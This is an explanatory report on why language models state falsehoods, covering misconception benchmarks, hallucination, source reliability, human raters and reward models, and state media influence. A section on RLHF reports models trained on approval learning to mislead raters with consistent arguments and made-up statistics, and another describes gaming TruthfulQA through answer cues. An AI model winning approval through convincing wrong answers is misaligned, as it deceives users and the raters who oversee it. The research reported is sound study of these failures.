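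These models are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual because each problem has one right answer and a program can list the wrong ones. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the models again did not favour the originals. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which also go through post-training. The results suggest that a developer who wants to remove falsehoods should worry more about systematic ones than about scattered mistakes.

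### Popular misconceptions

The most familiar consistent falsehoods are common misconceptions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects from health and law to superstition. They counted an answer as truthful if it stated nothing literally false, so "no comment" was acceptable. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

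Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another model family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The larger models did better on questions that the researchers wrote with the same wording patterns but that did not involve misconceptions. This supports their explanation that a bigger model learns the text more accurately, including people's false beliefs.

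Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they learned to write 380 more. Because the questions were selected this way, the 58% is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 was truthful in ordinary use.

The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the team behind the test, reports that the strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level, and that the most capable models now often score highest. It attributes much of the improvement to post-training. Models with only pretraining now also seem to improve with size, but they score well below finished chatbots of similar general ability. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) also describes current models as approaching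 the human baseline.

A high score on the current version of TruthfulQA is weaker evidence of truthfulness than it looks, because the answers contain clues. This version asks a model to choose between one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier from six features, including length, hedging words and the number of negatives. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negatives helped most, which makes sense because the right answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. An older version with more answer choices was even easier to game. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on it with the question hidden.

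There is little sign that models owed their earlier scores to such tricks. When the test's creators compared the two versions, nearly all models did better on the one with only two choices, although the extra choices in the other should have given a model using tricks more clues. Developers have probably taught models to reject many famous misconceptions. Fact-checkers have also written the most about these falsehoods, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle an obscure mistake that nobody has corrected.

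### Repeating a falsehood and inventing an answer

A model can also give a false answer that appears nowhere in its training text. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, and it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Few web pages probably contain that mistake. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough and produced a plausible-looking number. The researchers use the term "imitative falsehood" only for a false answer that is likely given the training text, such as the one about the mirror.

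The two kinds of error need different remedies. Removing superstitions from the training text should make a model less likely to repeat them, but would not teach it to multiply. Training a larger model on the same text should improve its multiplication, but without post-training, the larger model could repeat superstitions more often.

A language model would state some false things as fact, or hallucinate, even if every page in its corpus were true. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024, in a result Krestnikov cites, that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate that depends on its corpus. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in text like that corpus.

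Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these birthdays appear only once. A standard statistical estimate uses the share of items seen only once, here 20%, as the chance that the next item will be new. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of the birthday statements it writes will therefore be about birthdays it has never seen. No rule predicts a stranger's birthday, so the model will guess plausible dates for these and be right about once in 365 times, which means nearly a fifth of all its birthday statements will be false.

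The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern and that few pages mention, which includes much of what people ask about minor officials, small companies and local history. A finished chatbot doesn't have to invent birthdays, because developers can use post-training to teach it to say that it doesn't know. Its answers then resemble web text less closely, since people rarely publish pages about what they don't know.

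### Source labels in the training text

When two pages give different dates for a bridge, a careful reader checks who wrote each one. Pretraining gives a model little opportunity to learn this habit. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out that developers train models on documents from all kinds of sources, in no particular order and without labeling their origin. A model therefore has to tell sources apart mainly by style. It also rarely sees two documents on the same subject side by side, so it has little chance to learn from contradictions between them.

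Style can mislead a model as well as a filter. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Krestnikov, found that models trained on conflicting information tend to follow the more formal, better-written version. This would give the tidy tourist site with the wrong date a further advantage over the badly spelled forum post.

Developers could instead label each document, for example with the address of the website it came from. Ahdritz and Kleiman mention several such experiments between 2019 and 2025 and suggest that the method could help models judge sources. The models in those experiments were small and had no modern post-training.

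Labels would let a model learn that two sites give different dates, but not which site is right. Training would still reward the model for predicting 1912 after the tourist site's label and 1911 after the forum's. Someone would then have to choose which label the model answers under, or train it to favour sites that have proved accurate.

### Sources placed in front of the model

When a chatbot searches the web, the model usually receives the addresses of the pages. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models use them. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could already know the answers. Some documents imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia. Others imitated Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site or a rambling text by an unknown writer. They gave each document a matching address and told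 the models being tested to discard untrustworthy sources.

The researchers set three tasks. In one, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model had to reply that it did not know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures, and the model had to give the figure from the reliable one. In the third, the model had to summarize a reliable and an unreliable document without using anything that appeared only in the unreliable one. The table shows how often five models failed when the unreliable document came from the unknown writer and any reliable document imitated Britannica.

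| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a lone unreliable document | 96.2% | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Choose between two figures | 32.5% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Write a summary | 40.2% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica's figure over the unknown writer's. When it had only the unknown writer's document, it repeated that document's figure every time. This matters most for a data void, a subject with few reliable pages, because a search may return only unreliable ones.

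The models could usually tell which source was better when the researchers asked. In one test, Gemini had a Reuters article and an article from an unreliable site that gave different colours for a politician's shirt. It said in the same answer that it didn't know the colour and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. In another, it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction.

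All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the documents were mostly artificial. The models did worse on the real news articles, probably because reliable and unreliable news sites write in a similar style. GPT-4o failed to give the reliable article's version in 28.8% of those cases, compared with an average of 20.3% for the artificial documents.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measured smaller differences between sources. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site had given a different or matching figure, and asked for an updated answer. The figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers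 ran about 670,000 trials.

A model that takes account of reliability should change its answer more when the figure comes from a more reliable site. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the biggest changes always go with the most reliable sites and 0 if there is no connection. The correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for a site's popularity, so popularity mattered slightly more, but neither mattered much.

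Answers to these questions vary widely in size, from percentages to national statistics, which could hide a real effect, so the researchers also compared trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable site produced the bigger change in 51% or 52% of these comparisons, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's statement made no real difference.

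Newer and larger models were better at judging the figures but no better at judging the sites. When its original answer was correct and the site's figure was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Across all the models, a wrong answer moved further from the truth in 22.1% of trials and closer to it in 21.3%. Four of the five multipliers produced a false figure, so a model using ordinary search results would probably do better than this.

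The models could partly judge how reliable the sites were. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site's reliability first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert-based scores. Rating a site also made the models take its reliability into account slightly more, with the correlation between reliability and the site's influence on their answers rising to 0.09. The models made the best use of outside figures on the question sets where their own answers were already most accurate, so a search may help least on the subjects that the corpus covers worst.

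Even a useless source can influence a small model. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right. The professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog also made the suggested answer more likely, by nearly equal amounts. With two of the models, the researchers also described the source as a predictor with a stated accuracy. The suggested answer became more likely even when that accuracy was zero, which should have ruled the answer out.

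Models do better when the prompt contains a source's track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a twenty-week log of river forecasts by two people in a fictional village. One person had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credit when it came from the more accurate person, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave that person noticeably more credit on other natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. Search results rarely come with a log like this, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the site in training.

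Material in the prompt can also override a fact that a model seemed to know well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that one of Alibaba's models answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other chatbots agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In further tests, the model was less easily misled about a fact when it could also answer related questions about the same person or thing. Models are less likely to have that related knowledge about obscure subjects.

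Retrieved pages also often disagree with one another. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that 25% of open-ended factual questions bring up contradictory evidence, even when the question is clear. They gave three models 100 questions along with web pages that took opposite sides. About half of the individual claims in the models' answers were disputed, meaning that some of the pages supported them and others contradicted them. A claim that mentioned both views could count as supported by both sets of pages, so the scoring was lenient towards hedging. Telling the models to give a balanced answer barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the proportion of disputed claims fell from 51% to 50%.

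## Who labels a model's answers as true or false?

After pretraining, a model may give some probability to both 1911 and 1912 as the year the bridge opened. Post-training can make the model far more likely to answer with one of those dates. Much of post-training's influence comes from paid raters, who usually choose the best of several whole answers and rarely label a single claim as true or false. Accuracy is only one reason they might prefer an answer.

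### Who the raters are and what they look for

Shortly before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI described this work in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. They chose people who largely agreed with them on which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, and who wrote good replies to sensitive requests. The screening did not directly test whether people could check facts. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each.

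The instructions for the final evaluation called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They defined a truthful answer as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should reject the premise rather than reply vaguely that the matter was unclear. For most tasks, truthfulness mattered more than helpfulness. But a much more helpful answer could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

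When raters labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness, because the opposite rule would have meant deciding when the model should refuse to answer. OpenAI therefore used a stricter standard in the final evaluation than in training.

Any two of these raters agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.726 gives p = 0.84 or p = 0.16, so raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree as often as raters who were right 84% of the time. A high rate of agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard leads to accurate answers.

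### The raters behind Google's Gemini

Google gets many of its ratings from outside companies. One of them, the Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic, employed about 1,400 raters in the United States, as Fraizer reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. He graded and rewrote the model's answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products.

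Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* recounts a December 2024 TechCrunch report on a change in the guidance for GlobalLogic's raters. Before the change, raters could skip a question if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. One contractor objected that skipping had let raters pass the question to someone better qualified.

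Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that raters also judge things like formatting, which they can do without knowing the subject. That is a fair point, but its weight depends on how Google uses the ratings. For example, a rater with no medical training could tell that an answer about the dose of a heart drug is clear, but not that the dose is wrong. This does little harm if Google discounts the accuracy part of the rating, but if it averages overall scores, the clear writing raises the score of an answer that could injure someone.

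Ratings can also affect users without entering the training data. If a company tests two versions of a model and releases the one with the higher ratings, the ratings determine which version's answers people get. Some of the contractors' other work, such as Levario's rewriting, was closer to training than Google's statement about ratings might suggest.

Later reports were mostly about working conditions, which affect how carefully people can check. Tangermann, writing for the news site Futurism, recounted a September 2025 Guardian report that many of Google's raters worked in poor conditions and often saw extremely disturbing material. Goreja, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, relayed a WIRED report that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products had lost their jobs without warning. Some feared they had trained the systems that replaced them. Fraizer wrote that content moderators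 at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97% accuracy while managers limited how many questions they could ask one another.

Reviewers were already complaining about speed when Gemini was still called Bard. They told Bloomberg that they worked at a frantic pace for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The problem goes beyond Google's contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those with a target time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work. The union has an interest in these findings, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to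 respond, so the true percentages could be lower.

Some developers also learn from unpaid volunteers, who compare chatbots on public websites and often spend only about a minute on a judgment, according to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). At ten minutes per claim, checking an answer with 15 factual claims would take two and a half hours.

### How a comparison becomes training

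The raters' choices reach the model through a reward model, which learns to predict them. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the reward model gives both answers a score, r, and the difference between the scores becomes a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

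The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training uses the same penalty as pretraining, applied here to the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice.

Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. The reward model's average penalty is smallest when it predicts that choice with probability 0.6, so it learns to score the wrong answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference whether the raters liked the tone or believed the false claim, because it receives only the text and the choice.

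In the next step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the chatbot from drifting too far, the program subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. The quantity that it maximises is, on average:

r − β log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities of the answer under the new and starting models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the exact maximum, a score difference of 0.41 would multiply the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e^(0.41/β). With an illustrative β of 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the maximum, but it can still make a chatbot almost certain to give an answer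 that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

The method can also spread accurate judgments in the same way, and it seems to have helped overall in OpenAI's case. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, the trained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

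### When a majority vote helps

A common remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Voting has cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. But suppose the question touches on a common misconception, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single rater, and adding more raters lowers its accuracy further.

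| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 80% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% |

As with conflicting web pages, a majority vote among raters cancels out scattered errors but reinforces shared ones. A company that looks only at the votes can't tell which kind of error a question tends to produce, since 101 raters will reach a clear majority in either case.

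The calculation also assumes that the raters judge independently. If all three take their answer about the bridge from the same tourist site, the majority is no more reliable than that site.

### Do raters notice factual errors?

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggest that raters under ordinary conditions miss many factual errors, and that a confident tone makes them miss more. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited crowdworkers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error. A second group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

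The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to do the task lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed least about factual errors, probably because finding them takes more work than spotting a refusal.

First impressions also seem to have affected how raters judged accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors, even though being off topic doesn't make facts less accurate and the instructions were to judge the facts in absolute terms.

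In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. They themselves labelled a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive texts. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not a neutral standard, but their bias alone seems unlikely to explain why the two groups disagreed about which texts had more errors.

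Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since an assertive tone is justified when a model can answer the question reliably.

### When training rewards approval

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on approval from people who can be fooled. They gave a small Llama model long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. They trained it with two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on judgments of arguments about passages like these.

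Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They could read the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In a parallel test, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. For that test, the training had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest checks, to imitate how the students evaluated code.

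| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, judgments on similar questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple checks | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Before training, the question-answering model's wrong answers had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, which revealed the errors. After training, its wrong answers were argued consistently. One included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

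The raters used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not putting in less effort. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled raters far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

The time limit probably explains a good deal of this. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so raters had a fifth of the time they needed. But giving more time to the people who supply the training judgments may not be enough. The second reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and the model trained on it still became more misleading to hurried raters.

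These were small models by today's standards. A stronger model might give fewer wrong answers, but its arguments for them might be more convincing.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Some judgments have no correct answer for a hurried rater to miss, and the rater may have had no opinion until asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in the data companies use to train reward models. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, as if they had no lasting view to report.

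Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two public datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, PRISM, a rater scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user had typed "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, 20% received scores at least 15 points apart. In the other, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

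These inconsistencies can change which requests are labeled harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the difference may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model. They add that consistency checks can't detect people who understand the criteria differently. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting.

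The argument applies less to plain facts, such as the year a bridge opened, than to judgments of harm or tone, because plain facts don't depend on anyone's attitude. But most comparisons involve both. Two raters who know that a blunt diagnosis is correct may still disagree about whether it is better than a vaguer, kinder one, and the reward model receives only their choices. Developers can avoid this problem where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may matter less as training with such checks spreads, but they expect ratings to stay important for safety and evaluation.

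### Experts, scoring guides and answer keys

Companies now pay much more for raters who know the subject. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge, which supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to companies like OpenAI and Meta at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $25, so experts can cover only a small part of what people ask a chatbot.

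Expertise helps most where a layperson would see nothing wrong. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to help build a test of reward models for Meta. The questions combined text and images and covered mathematics and 30 college subjects. The researchers first selected answers whose final result matched the existing answer key. Three experts then read the reasoning behind each answer, and the majority decided whether it was sound. The team threw out about 40% of these answers for flawed reasoning, although a rater with only the key would have passed them all.

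Even experts needed clear instructions. In early trials, all three agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some had marked answers down over details that the picture left unclear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, and unanimous agreement rose to 75%. Some of that gain probably came from ignoring the unclear details, so it doesn't show that the experts became more accurate.

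A written scoring guide, often called a rubric, goes further by splitting the verdict into separate points. For a question about the bridge, it might give one mark for the year and another for naming the engineer. This makes a rater less likely to reward a confident tone. A model can also apply the same guide to far more answers, as DeepSeek's does when it grades its own training answers against written criteria. But whoever writes the guide decides in advance which facts count as correct.

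Benchmarks have the same weakness, because somebody has to write the answer key. The TruthfulQA researchers wrote their own answers, and NVIDIA took its answers from Wikipedia. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, the "correct" answers were those that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. That works well for reading comprehension, where a patient reader can find the answer in the passage, but less well for facts about the world, where people can share a misconception however long they take.

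### Keeping disagreement instead of averaging it away

A majority vote and a reward-model score both don't show how divided the raters were or why. A 60–40 split could mean that every rater was unsure, or that two groups firmly disagreed. The formula gives a score difference of 0.41 in both cases. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the individual judgments. For example, a reward model could predict the whole spread of ratings or adapt to different groups of users.

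It is hard to tell a legitimate difference of opinion from a mistake. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, propose a test for subjective tasks such as naming the emotion in a post. A label is reasonable if someone who would have chosen another can still follow valid reasoning for it. To apply this automatically, they put a text and its label among the examples in a language model's prompt and ask the model to label the same text. Because the model could simply copy the label, they treat the original as probably wrong if the model gives a different one.

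The larger models mostly copied genuine labels and often rejected random ones. They also rejected combined labels, such as majority votes, more often than individual raters' labels, which suggests that combining them can produce a label that makes less sense than the originals.

This standard does not work for facts, because a label can be reasonable but false. Someone who reads 1912 on the mason's plaque can reason validly and still get the wrong year. The method also relies on what the language model has already learned, which could include the same misconception.

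For factual questions, disagreement may be more useful as a sign of which answers need checking. Suppose an expert who is always right settles every question on which the same three raters disagree. When each rater is right 80% of the time, they disagree on 48% of questions, and the final answer is wrong only if all three are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. On the misconception, where each is right 40% of the time, they disagree on 72% of questions, and accuracy rises from 35.2% under majority voting to 78.4%.

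Real experts make mistakes, and sending them half of all questions would be expensive. The gain also depends on the raters being independent, because if all three make the same mistake on a question, it never reaches the expert.

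## Do governments shape models by controlling the media they learn from?

Where a government controls the press, hundreds of newspapers and websites may carry the same claim in nearly the same words, and few pages contradict it. Falsehoods, true claims and one-sided opinions can all spread this way. A model that learns from those pages may repeat the official version even though nobody at the AI company chose it.

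In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe six studies of whether governments shape models by controlling the media they learn from. Five concern China, and the last compares 37 other countries. The researchers focused on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts, curates or directs. They collected about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles, some from commercial papers, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. Another 199,000 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

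### Official wording in a public corpus

The researchers first searched for this material in CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl's archive, which has 189 million documents in Chinese. They listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and measured how far the lists overlapped. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the measure is:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

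The researchers counted two documents as a match if the pair scored at least 0.2. Two documents with 100 runs each would score 0.2 if they shared 20 of them. To check this cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved one document copying the other or both copying a common source, and the other assistant judged that 94.8% did.

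More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the average rate. Documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues report that documents sharing wording with state-coordinated media were, overall, about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. However, they identified the first group by wording and the second by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, so the like-for-like ratio is about 12.

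Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who blocked every state outlet would therefore still collect most of this text. Most matching documents shared only some passages with an official article, often stock political phrases, so the 1.64% measures how far official wording has spread, not how many complete propaganda articles the corpus contains.

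### Phrases that commercial models know by heart

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that the companies' models had seen the same material. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending, allowing for small differences.

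The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. A model exactly reproduced one formula about following Xi Jinping's thought, which ends with a call to strengthen the "Four Confidences" and achieve the "Two Upholds". A model is unlikely to produce that wording by chance.

These percentages do not measure how much state-coordinated media the models learned from. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, and the researchers chose phrases that were common and distinctive. A slogan could also reach a model through a foreign newspaper that quotes it or an essay that mocks it. The researchers found that models could also reproduce some whole paragraphs, which are less likely to have come from such sources.

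### Adding scripted news to a model's training

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the versions the same post-training in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

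After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the effect does not come only from training on more Chinese text or on coverage of the same events.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a version further trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. A version further trained on 64,000 scripted articles instead answered that China is a democracy.

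This is the best evidence that state-scripted text can cause such a change, because the researchers controlled what the model learned. But the set-up probably made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. Llama's training data had little other Chinese text to counter the articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have a stronger effect. In commercial models, such articles are usually mixed in with trillions of other tokens. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

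The paper also reports a repeat of the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. In the main experiment, the effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over most to Japanese, then Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and less to languages such as Spanish. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English.

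### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, for other questions.

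The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more answers. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not about Britain or the United States. Correcting the judges' verdicts with a sample of human verdicts made little difference.

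The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users. They took 822 questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. In a wider sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, so any slant in the answers could reach people who never used the chatbot.

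None of these comparisons measured accuracy, and English answers are not a neutral standard, because English-language reporting on China has its own omissions and hostility. A more favourable answer in Chinese might correct an unfair one in English, or it might leave out something important.

### Thirty-seven countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Finland. One government can influence much of the text in such a language, but no single government can do that for Spanish.

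Researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less press freedom a country had, the more its national language tended to produce the favourable answer. In the freest countries, using the national language made little difference or produced slightly more critical answers.

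### Could something else explain the pattern?

This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Their languages may have less text on the web, or people there may be more polite about those in power. The researchers ruled out some explanations. The trend did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply make models more flattering about every government. Results were similar when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

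Those checks cannot separate state control from other reasons people might write favourably about their own government, such as national pride. They also cannot show whether promotion or censorship matters more. A model might become more favourable to a government because its training data includes thousands of official articles or because it includes few critical ones.

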